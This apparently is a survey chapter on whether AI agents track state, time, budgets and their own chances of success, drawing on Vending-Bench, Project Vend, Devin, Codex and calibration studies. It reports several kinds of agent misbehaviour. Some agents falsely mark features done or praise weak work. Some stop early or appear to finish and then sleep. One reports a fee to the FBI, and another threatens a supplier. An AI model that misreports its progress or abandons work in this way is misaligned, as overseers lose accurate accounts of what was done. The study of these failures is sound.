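*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested state tracking in a setting closer to a job, a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic's Project Vend later ran a similar business with a real shop. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It ordered stock from suppliers by email, set prices, and sent instructions to a sub-agent that filled the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The agent could read only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it had a scratchpad and two databases for notes.

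The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing. All the models had runs that failed, usually in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock them. The goods often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error, and the agent looked for an explanation.

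In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation, but the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its order arrived, and spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier with legal action.

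These agents remembered their orders but drew a false conclusion about an order's status, which checking the inventory again later in the day would have corrected. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after noticing that the delivery email was dated later than its attempt to stock the machine.

GPT-4o mini agents that could read 60,000 tokens of history did worse than those that could read 10,000. Extra notes didn't necessarily help either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved one. Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day a model's context window filled and the day its sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full.

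They infer that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns, which goes a little too far. The timing is good evidence that long inputs alone did not cause the collapse, because the input stops growing once the window is full. But a full window keeps dropping old messages for as long as the run continues, so an agent could still lose something important fifty days later. The delivery mistakes are better evidence, because in those cases the agent had the relevant email and misread it.

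The models in these runs date from early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer test of the same kind, reports that Vending-Bench 2 now runs for a simulated year and that one version makes several agents compete. It also notes that a final result alone doesn't explain much about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent could misjudge many of its deliveries and still finish the year with a lot of money if it checked again before doing anything drastic.

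### Telling agents how much time or budget is left

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that models process tokens and have no direct access to elapsed time. It tested models on pairs of tasks in which the more complicated-looking task was not necessarily the slower one. The models did no better than chance at predicting which task would take them longer.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether telling agents the remaining time helps them reach a deal before a deadline. Pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Each message used up time at a simulated speaking rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. Agents running the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they knew only the total time allowed, and in 32%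 when they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents who saw the countdown were far more likely to accept one.

The agents could evidently negotiate, since they reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns. Sehgal and colleagues also tried reminding the agents at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without saying how much time was left, and this worked better than the countdown. So at least part of the countdown's benefit came from prompting the agents to hurry rather than from telling them the remaining time.

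In a later batch, they told the agents to work out the elapsed time before each move. GPT-5.1's deal rate rose from 2% to 36%, above the 24% it reached with the countdown. It could already have worked out the time from the conversation, but it didn't until instructed to. The same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 16% to 14%, whereas a countdown raised it to 35%. Across ten models and settings, the countdown made a statistically clear difference in only five. These were all short negotiations, so they can't show how an agent would pace itself over three days.

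A budget of tool calls is easier to track than time, because the harness can count the calls. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had used and had left. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, the count raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, from 12.6% to 14.6%. Without the count, agents often stopped with many calls left, either because they thought they had the answer or were stuck.

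Whether showing the count saves money depends on the comparison. With a budget of 10 calls per tool and the count in view, the agent got 12.8% of questions right at 6.8 cents per question. The uninformed agent needed a budget of 100 to reach about the same accuracy, at 9.9 cents. But with a budget of 10, the uninformed agent cost only 5.2 cents and got 10.3% right. So the count made the agent use more of a small budget, which raised the cost. Liu and colleagues' tracker also began with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, so the count alone may not explain the improvement.

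The most recent experiments used models released in 2026. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. All the agents could check a clock. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 39%, and Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, in only 4%. Given 75 seconds for one question, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

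Access to the time was therefore not enough to keep an agent on schedule, though it was enough for the agent to report how long a run had taken. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents for the duration of a finished run, Sol's typical answer was off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's answer was off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two models' answers by about 2.6. An elapsed-time tool made all the estimates almost exact. The model gets this kind of self-knowledge mostly from its surroundings, and the harness can easily supply it.

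Whether an agent needs to track its time depends on the task. In nearly two thirds of the tasks, an agent got the same score with its longest time limit as with its shortest, which was typically one sixteenth as long. A migration agent with a fixed maintenance window has to know when the window closes, but one without a deadline can usually stop once it has migrated the tables. An agent can also keep to time without working. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

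### Stopping early for fear of running out

A wrong estimate of the remaining budget can be worse than having no estimate. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5, running in the company's coding agent Devin, kept track of how much of its context window it had used. When it judged the window nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, often with plenty of room remaining. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

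Cognition's engineers had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop the model from finishing early. They also enabled a version with a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as though it had ample room and worked normally. Cognition gives no success rates, but in this case the agent worked better when misled about its budget than when it relied on its own estimate of the real one. Anthropic added its context resets because the model could still rush to finish after compaction alone.

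Agents also stop early for other reasons, and a harness can prevent that without telling the model anything. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce the results of research papers, a job that can take twelve hours. Their harness disabled the command for ending the task during the early part of a run. They also cut recordings of very long runs into overlapping pieces, each starting with the task description, and trained the model to continue from them. The average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and the benchmark score rose from 39% to 56%. The model had learned to continue from an incomplete history, though the extra hours of work presumably account for much of the gain in score.

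### Progress files, task lists and summaries

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes the best-known arrangement for work across several context windows. An initial session sets up the project. Each later session makes some progress, then updates a file called claude-progress.txt. The next session reads that file and the version history (the record of every change to the code). Anthropic's engineers borrowed these habits from human programmers.

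The setup also includes a list of features to build, which often has more than 200 items according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside summary of Anthropic's post. The list addresses a failure in which the agent in a later session saw how much already existed and declared the whole project finished. A progress file that records only completed work makes this mistake more likely, because the record can be long whether the application is half-built or complete. The version history can show exactly what changed, but it doesn't show what is still missing.

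A task list works only if the agent marks it correctly, and agents often ticked off features they hadn't tested from end to end. In a later harness, Anthropic therefore had a second agent judge the work by clicking through the running application like a user. The first agent had tended to praise its own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The second was also lenient at first, approving work even after finding real faults in it, but its instructions were easier to fix. In one comparison, a single agent built a program for designing video games, but the game in it didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a working game but cost more than twenty times as much.

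There have been a few attempts to remove such supports. When Cognition relied on the notes that Sonnet 4.5 wrote unprompted instead of the company's own summary system, performance got worse. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and the model could not tell what it would need to know later. It sometimes used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model save notes on the developer's own systems but doesn't ensure that the notes are complete.

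Anthropic's engineer removed parts of the later harness one at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent no longer needed the harness to divide the work into short sprints. Without the planning agent, however, it started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. The separate checker was still worth using on work near the limit of what the model could do alone, but not on easier work. None of these trials removed only the progress file and measured how many jobs still succeeded, so they don't show that agents need one.

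Sinha and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on their much simpler task. When the model could see only its most recent turns, it kept an accurate total for longer because fewer of its old mistakes were in view. This worked because the next step requires only the latest total. In the migration, however, the merged accounts in table 14 may matter two days later. An agent that sees less history needs a record that includes such exceptions, and somebody has to foresee which ones will matter.

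### How much is the model and how much is the harness

If an agent finishes a three-day job with good notes, a good task list and a second agent checking its work, it is hard to say how much of the state tracking the model did. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues call this one of the field's most important open measurement problems. Their survey sorts methods by where they keep the information a long task needs: inside one context window, in a harness that outlasts the window during one task, or in storage that persists across tasks.

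Swapping models and harnesses is one way to separate their effects. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this for 34 tasks with time limits of up to 80 minutes. They measured how strongly an agent's running time followed the requested time on the same task. A value of 1 means that running time rises in proportion to the requested time, and 0 means that the request makes no difference.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
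| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

For this skill, changing the model shifted the result by about 0.7, and changing the harness shifted it by about 0.15. The gap may be smaller for remembering which tables are finished, because a file can store most of that information.

In the table, Codex helped both models by about the same amount, but other harness features don't help every model equally. Context resets were essential for Sonnet 4.5 and useless for Opus 4.5. When a harness's contribution depends this much on the model, neither can be assigned a fixed share of the credit, and a result for one pairing may not carry over to another.

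Chen and colleagues add that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers are turning to measuring individual steps. For the migration, the firm could compare the agent's notes with the database after each table. A failed job would then yield up to sixty results instead of one, and each would show whether the agent had misread a correct record or the harness had given it a wrong one.

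## Experiments on whether agents can predict their own success

A correct progress record tells the migration agent that the table with a dozen date formats hasn't been migrated yet. To decide whether to attempt that table or hand it to a specialist, the agent also needs to estimate how likely its script is to work. Researchers test such estimates by asking a model for its chance of success and comparing the answer with the outcome.

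### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the agent estimates its chances for five tables and then tries them all.

| Table | Estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | Converted |
| B | 80% | Converted |
| C | 70% | Failed |
| D | 60% | Converted |
| E | 50% | Failed |

The agent's average estimate was 70%, but it converted only three of the five tables, or 60%, so it was overconfident by ten points. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. Over many tables, a well-calibrated agent would convert about 70% of the ones it gave a 70% chance.

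Discrimination is an agent's ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one converted table and one failed table in which the converted table had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. Here there are six pairs, and only C and D are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

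An agent's estimates can be right on average without ranking tasks well, and the reverse is also possible. If the agent lowered every estimate by ten points, its average would be right and its AUROC would still be 0.83. If it said 60% for every table, its estimates would match its success rate exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the firm couldn't use the estimates to decide which tables to give to the specialist. A firm with records of past jobs can correct a consistent bias by arithmetic, but it can't correct a bad ordering that way.

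Kadavath and colleagues began this line of research in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They introduced P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, and found that models could predict fairly well which questions they would get right. Because an agent's success depends on a series of actions, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) replaced P(IK) with P(IS), the probability that an agent will succeed.

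### One-dollar contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task and, separately, attempted it. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning so that a model could not solve the task in its hidden reasoning and report the result as a prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

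In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. It could accept or decline each contract. A correct solution earned a dollar, a wrong one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. Half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve. It saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next.

If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the solvable contracts, all of them, and earn 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts everything or declines at random has an expected profit of zero, because it accepts equal shares of both kinds.

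Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no money. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, with only slight gains in AUROC.

Sonnet 3.5 could profit without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones because it had not been making full use of its existing ability to do so. Suppose a model gives four solvable tasks chances of 95%, 90%, 85% and 75%, and four unsolvable ones 88%, 80%, 70% and 65%. The AUROC is 0.81. If the model accepts anything above 50%, it accepts all eight contracts and breaks even. If it accepts only those at 85% or above, it takes three solvable contracts and one unsolvable one, and earns 25 cents per contract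 offered. Raising the threshold increases the profit without changing the estimates or the AUROC.

Barkan and colleagues attribute the high bar to risk aversion. An agent that cares only about expected profit should set its bar at 50% in this game. Each model's decisions were quite consistent with a single bar, which was above 50%. A small drop in a model's estimates could therefore push many contracts below its bar. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its average estimate did, as the researchers would expect from a very risk-averse model.

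Two other explanations fit the results. The instructions told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about and to be more judicious after a failure, so some of their caution may have come from following instructions. The researchers also inferred risk aversion by assuming that the models acted on their stated estimates. A model that gives its chance of success as 80% but acts as if it were closer to 50% would look risk-averse even if it weren't.

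The contracts also left out tasks near the edge of a model's ability, where an estimate would be most useful and presumably hardest to make. Apart from small adjustments for two models released later, all the tasks came from a set that every model had solved or a set that every model had failed. Even so, every model remained overconfident. Each still predicted success more than half the time after seeing itself fail at about half the tasks it tried.

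### Estimates during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which takes many tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

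The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below where it had started. They quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. Later their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they would fail too, and the separation shrank. An agent that has edited ten files and fixed several errors has made visible progress whether or not the final result works.

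Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to four files on average. A separate agent, running on the same model as the one that wrote the code, estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. This reviewer could read files but not run code or tests. The table gives its average prediction after seeing the finished code, and its AUROC at three points.

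| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after ordinary review | AUROC after looking for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, the reviewer predicted success slightly better before any code existed than after an ordinary review. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The reviewer first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know an exact name inside Chromium and had nowhere to look it up. After reading the finished code and finding the logic sound, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. With only 100 tasks, however, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, and a score near 0.6 is weak anyway.

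Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In a task from a library catalogue, the reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review. When asked to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and it gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good code as for bad, so subtracting a constant would have had the same benefit. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for code that failed, which suggests that looking for bugs helped them tell bad code from good, although the sample is again too small to be sure. Looking for bugs also cost about twice as much per task.

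The estimates made during the work seem to contradict Barkan and colleagues' findings. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed unfinished runs, its average estimate of the chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which was well below the actual success rate of 27%. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, a decline that Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in those that failed, so the decline was almost useless for predicting the outcome.

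Claude models became more confident in one study and less confident in the other, and several differences between the experiments could explain this. In the first, the model rated its own work partway through, with its reasoning still in view. In the second, a fresh reviewer read someone else's half-finished work and was told to consider signs of confusion. The studies also used different models (Sonnet in one, Opus 4.5 in the other), and the second set of tasks was harder. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The most likely cause seems to be who makes the judgment, since the same partial work can look like steady progress to the worker and an unfinished job to a reviewer.

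In both results, confidence mostly drifted with the amount of work done, and whether it rose or fell was a poor guide to whether that work would succeed. This matters more for an agent's decisions than the points on which the results differ. A falling estimate can look like improving self-knowledge when it isn't. At the halfway point, Claude's overconfidence had shrunk from 31 points to 10, but its AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separate successes from failures, had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

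More recent papers report similar results. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several measures of uncertainty in five models during long research tasks. All the measures predicted failure only weakly until the agent was 80% to 90% of the way through, when stopping would save little of the work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that current models cannot find the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps.

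### Training a model to predict failure

Training can improve a model's predictions of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of household, puzzle and shopping tasks in simulated environments. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. This reward is highest on average when the model states its true probability of success. On recorded runs, the AUROC of its estimates rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

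Part of that gain comes from the fact that failed runs tend to go on longer, so the step number alone helps predict failure. In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did as well as the trained model or better.

Hathidara separated these effects by comparing different attempts at the same task. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In the migration, such an agent might know that the table with the mixed dates is hard, which helps it decide whether to hand that table over, but be much less able to notice halfway through that today's script is going wrong.

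### Newer models

In preliminary runs for *AgentTime*, the 2026 study of agents working to a time limit, agents had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

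Opus 5's modesty may be weak evidence about its self-knowledge. It averaged 96.8% on these tasks, so it had little room to guess too high. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it guessed 86% both times. The older models also tended to guess around 80%, whatever the result. A model with a fixed idea of a decent score would seem overconfident when its work was poor and underconfident once its work improved. On the one project that went very badly, a rebuild of the PHP language, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

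These are estimates of a score rather than a chance of success, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested only a few models. But Sol averaged 82% on the same tasks, so misjudging its own results didn't prevent it from doing most of the work.

### Knowing when a tool is needed

An agent also has to judge which parts of a job it can do from what it already knows. *From Knowing to Acting*, whose yes-or-no marking of subtasks was described earlier, tests this with a set of 1,076 tasks called KAware. Of these, 310 require tools, 398 can be done without any, and the rest mix the two. Each of 18 models first named the tools a task would need, without carrying it out. It then worked on the task freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it called.

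Each list of tools is scored by its overlap with the correct list, which is the number of tools on both lists divided by the number on either. If a task needs no tools, an empty list scores 1 and any other list scores 0. A model's "knowing" score *k* is its average overlap when naming tools, and its "acting" score *a* is its average overlap when working. The self-awareness score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ka*/(*k* + *a*), which is low if either is low.

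On the tasks that needed no tools, Qwen3-max got 96% right, even though it usually classified them as needing a tool and usually called one. Its knowing score was 13.3 out of 100 and its acting score was 18.6, so its self-awareness score was 15.5. GPT-5 had the highest self-awareness score on these tasks, 72.2, but got only 61% of them right.

Across the 18 models, the paper's published scores for tasks without tools give a correlation of about −0.67 between self-awareness and success, so models with better self-awareness tended to succeed less often. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the two are strongly correlated. Its results section reports a close correlation only on tasks that strictly require tools.

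Even there, the correlation is weak evidence about self-knowledge. On those tasks, every model's knowing score was between 96 and 100, while success rates ranged from 54% to 98%. Almost all the variation in the self-awareness score therefore came from the acting score, which falls when an agent doesn't call the tools it needs. An agent that never looks up a live exchange rate, for example, will give the wrong rate. Such failures lower both the self-awareness score and the success rate, whether or not the models differ in what they know about themselves.

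Unnecessary calls do have downsides. On the tasks without tools, the models with the best scores averaged less than one call per task, and some with poor scores made more than two. In the migration, an agent that checked a manual before every step would be slower and more expensive, but it might also make fewer mistakes. A firm would probably accept that trade. It should worry instead about an agent that doesn't check the manual because it is confident it remembers how the old system stored its dates.

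### Recognising an impossible task

Some tasks are impossible for any agent. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took ordinary computer tasks and made them impossible or unclear. One task required recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The researchers distinguish recognizing such problems from estimating capability, because the obstacle is in the task, not the agent.

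GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks (84%) but gave a fully correct response in only 26 (41%). A correct response required the agent to avoid making up a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. These strict requirements may explain some of the gap, but the results show that recognising a problem and acting on it are separate skills.

The researchers then had software search for a better harness, changing the instructions and control flow but not the model. On the tasks used for the search, the share of fully correct responses rose from 45% to 94%. On new shopping tasks, a harness selected in the same way brought no improvement and reduced the share of possible tasks that the agent solved from 59% to 28%. Rewarding an agent only for knowing its limits may produce one that gives up too easily.

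### Estimates from a track record

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models finish a task and state their confidence. They then searched a record of each model's past work for the 50 cases most similar in both task and stated confidence. The share of those cases that had succeeded was one estimate. The model also read some of the cases and gave a revised estimate, and the researchers averaged the two.

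On AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated phone apps, this raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 80.5% of all tasks, and on 89.2% of those left after the system set aside the 10% with the lowest estimates. If every task set aside had been a failure, the rate would have reached 89.4%, so nearly all of them must have been failures.

The grades in the record need to come from outside the model. The method kept most of its value when the grades came from a separate judge that was right about 91% of the time. It did worse with the model's own grades than with no grades, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes. Another model's record was somewhat less useful than the model's own, which suggests that the record reflects the model's particular weaknesses as well as the general difficulty of tasks. In the migration, the harness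 could keep such a record and give the agent a figure for each table, so the agent would need very little insight into its own abilities.

### When an estimate is worth having

Suppose that an attempt at the difficult table costs the firm *c*, and having a specialist do it costs *h*. If the agent tries and fails, the firm pays the specialist anyway, plus *D* for any damage the failure did before somebody noticed. With a probability of success *p*, trying costs *c* + (1 − *p*)(*h* + *D*) on average. This is less than *h* when

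*p* > (*c* + *D*) / (*h* + *D*).

Suppose an attempt costs $5 and the specialist costs $500. If failure does no damage, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. This requires hardly any self-knowledge, so even a very overconfident agent would usually make the right choice. If a failed attempt does $20,000 of damage, the threshold rises to about 97.6%. The agent then has to tell a 95% chance from a 99% chance, and the experiments give no evidence that current models can do that unaided.

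Capability estimates matter when failure has serious consequences, the agent can decline the work or hand it over, and nobody can easily check the result. If a check catches a failure before it does any harm, *D* is close to zero and a rough estimate is enough. Running the script on a test copy first and comparing the results is one such check.

Retries can make success much more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a test reliably recognises success, then the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.3, five attempts give an 83% chance of success and ten give 97%. The agent doesn't need to know *p* to follow the rule "try again until the test passes", and the harness can enforce that rule. Tests after each step also keep small errors from building up over the sixty tables.

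Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood one of the date formats may misunderstand it every time. The harness can limit the loss by sending the table to the specialist after, say, three failures. Those failures are better evidence of the agent's ability than the percentages most models give when asked. But they are available only after the agent has tried, so they don't help when a single failure would be a disaster.

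The test itself may also be faulty. Comparing row counts, for example, can pass a script that swaps days and months in every date, because the number of rows stays the same. If a test always passes a good script but also passes a bad one with probability *f*, and the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted script is good is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.3, that is about 98% when *f* = 0.01 and 81% when *f* = 0.1. For a table where the agent succeeds only one time in twenty, it is 34% when *f* = 0.1. For such a table the firm needs either a better test or a fairly accurate estimate of the agent's chances, because each retry gives a bad script another chance to pass.

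## What working agents are told about themselves, and how they fare over weeks

Companies that sell agents have to decide what to tell the agents about themselves, and these choices are a rough guide to what the agents turned out to need. The clearest example is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, because OpenAI publishes its harness code.

### What OpenAI tells Codex

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* contains a full set of starting instructions. The first two sentences identify the model as Codex, based on GPT-5, running as a coding agent on a user's computer. Long rules about how to work come next. The harness then adds facts about the session, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. They include a list of tools, a message about permissions, the user's standing instructions, and a short note of the current folder and the shell (the program that runs typed commands). In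 February 2026 a developer added the date and time zone, in a change called *feat: add local date/timezone to turn environment context*.

| Kind | What OpenAI supplies | When it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General facts about AI | Almost nothing | Fixed |
| Self-locating knowledge | Name, model family, and that it runs on a user's computer | Fixed |
| | Current folder, shell, date, time zone | Every session, and during one if they change |
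| State tracking | A planning tool, and a rule to mark every planned item done, blocked or cancelled before finishing | The plan changes as work proceeds |
| Permission knowledge | Which folders it may write to, whether it has network access, when to ask the user | With the user's settings |
| | No destructive commands unless the user requests or approves them | Fixed |
| Capability estimate | A list of tools, and a rule to stop after going over the same files without progress | The list of tools can change |

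The only remark about AI in general is a warning not to design web pages that look like "AI slop". Neither the starting instructions nor the session messages include the time, money or context window remaining, whether the job is a test, or how often Codex succeeds at similar work. Bolin's example has no separate entry for the operating system, though the shell's name is a hint. To carry information between sessions, users can write AGENTS.md files, which the harness adds to the conversation at the start.

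If the user changes the permissions halfway through a session, Codex adds a new message rather than editing the old one, because an edit would make the server reprocess everything after it. The model may then have two descriptions of its permissions in its context, and it has to follow the later one.

OpenAI also enforces these limits outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and on a user's own machine the operating system confines the agent, typically to the current project. Telling the model about these limits presumably keeps it from wasting steps on commands that will fail. But Bolin adds that the permissions message describes only the restrictions on Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

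OpenAI has been much less careful about the model's name than about the date. The developer who added the date took care that the harness would not keep using an old one, but the guide recommends the words "based on GPT-5" for a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In *使用 mitmproxy 抓取 codex 数据包* ("Capturing Codex data packets with mitmproxy"), the blogger coolbeevip recorded a request to GPT-5.4 with the same description. It appears again on the software documentation site docs.rs, in the GPT-5.5 entry of another developer's tool that replaces the name "Codex" with its own. OpenAI may simply mean the GPT-5 family. Even so, if agents needed to know their exact version to write software, someone would probably have corrected the line by now.

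The guide also lists the passages on working autonomously, exploring code, using tools and designing web pages as the most critical, and leaves the identity line off that list. It advises developers to remove requests for progress updates, because these can make the model stop before the job is finished. So OpenAI wants the agent to record its progress but not announce it, at least in the models this advice was written for.

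### Other agents, and why prompts are imperfect evidence

Anthropic's Claude Code handles progress and permissions similarly. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* records that the agent works through a visible task list and needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, unless the user turns on automatic approval. The user can also see how much of the context window is in use.

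A general assistant is told a different mix of things. Two users, Rutledge and baoyu, posted what appear to be the instructions for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser (*ChatGPT Agent System Prompt*). Their copies open almost identically, which makes them more credible. The model is told that it is ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI, that its knowledge ends in June 2024, and what today's date is. It is also told that the user may already be logged in to websites, and that it is allowed to make everyday purchases but not to transfer money between banks.

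The knowledge cutoff is useful when combined with the current date, because the agent can then work out how old its knowledge is. It is harder to argue that the agent's work requires it to know that it is a language model. It could order groceries without knowing this, although a true answer matters to people who ask ChatGPT what it is.

The ban on bank transfers is explained as being "for legal reasons", so it reflects OpenAI's concern about liability as well as the needs of the task. Willison (2025) found that the instructions for Operator, an earlier OpenAI browsing agent, listed song lyrics as a forbidden subject alongside weapons and gambling. He guessed that OpenAI feared lawsuits from the music industry.

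An item's absence from the prompt is no more conclusive, because the harness may enforce the rule or training may already have taught it. OpenAI did tune the Codex instructions against internal tests, which makes them better evidence than instructions written out of habit, but the guide doesn't give results for individual lines.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, built the shop with Anthropic and did the physical work. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers on Slack. It kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context window.

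Claudius's instructions gave its name, email address, starting balance, and the locations of its storeroom and machine. They also described it as "a digital agent" that could pay people at Andon Labs by the hour for physical tasks. The instructions therefore told Claudius directly what it was, and hinted fairly clearly that it could not do physical tasks itself.

The business lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It gave discount codes to anyone who argued for them. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it began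 offering them again within days.

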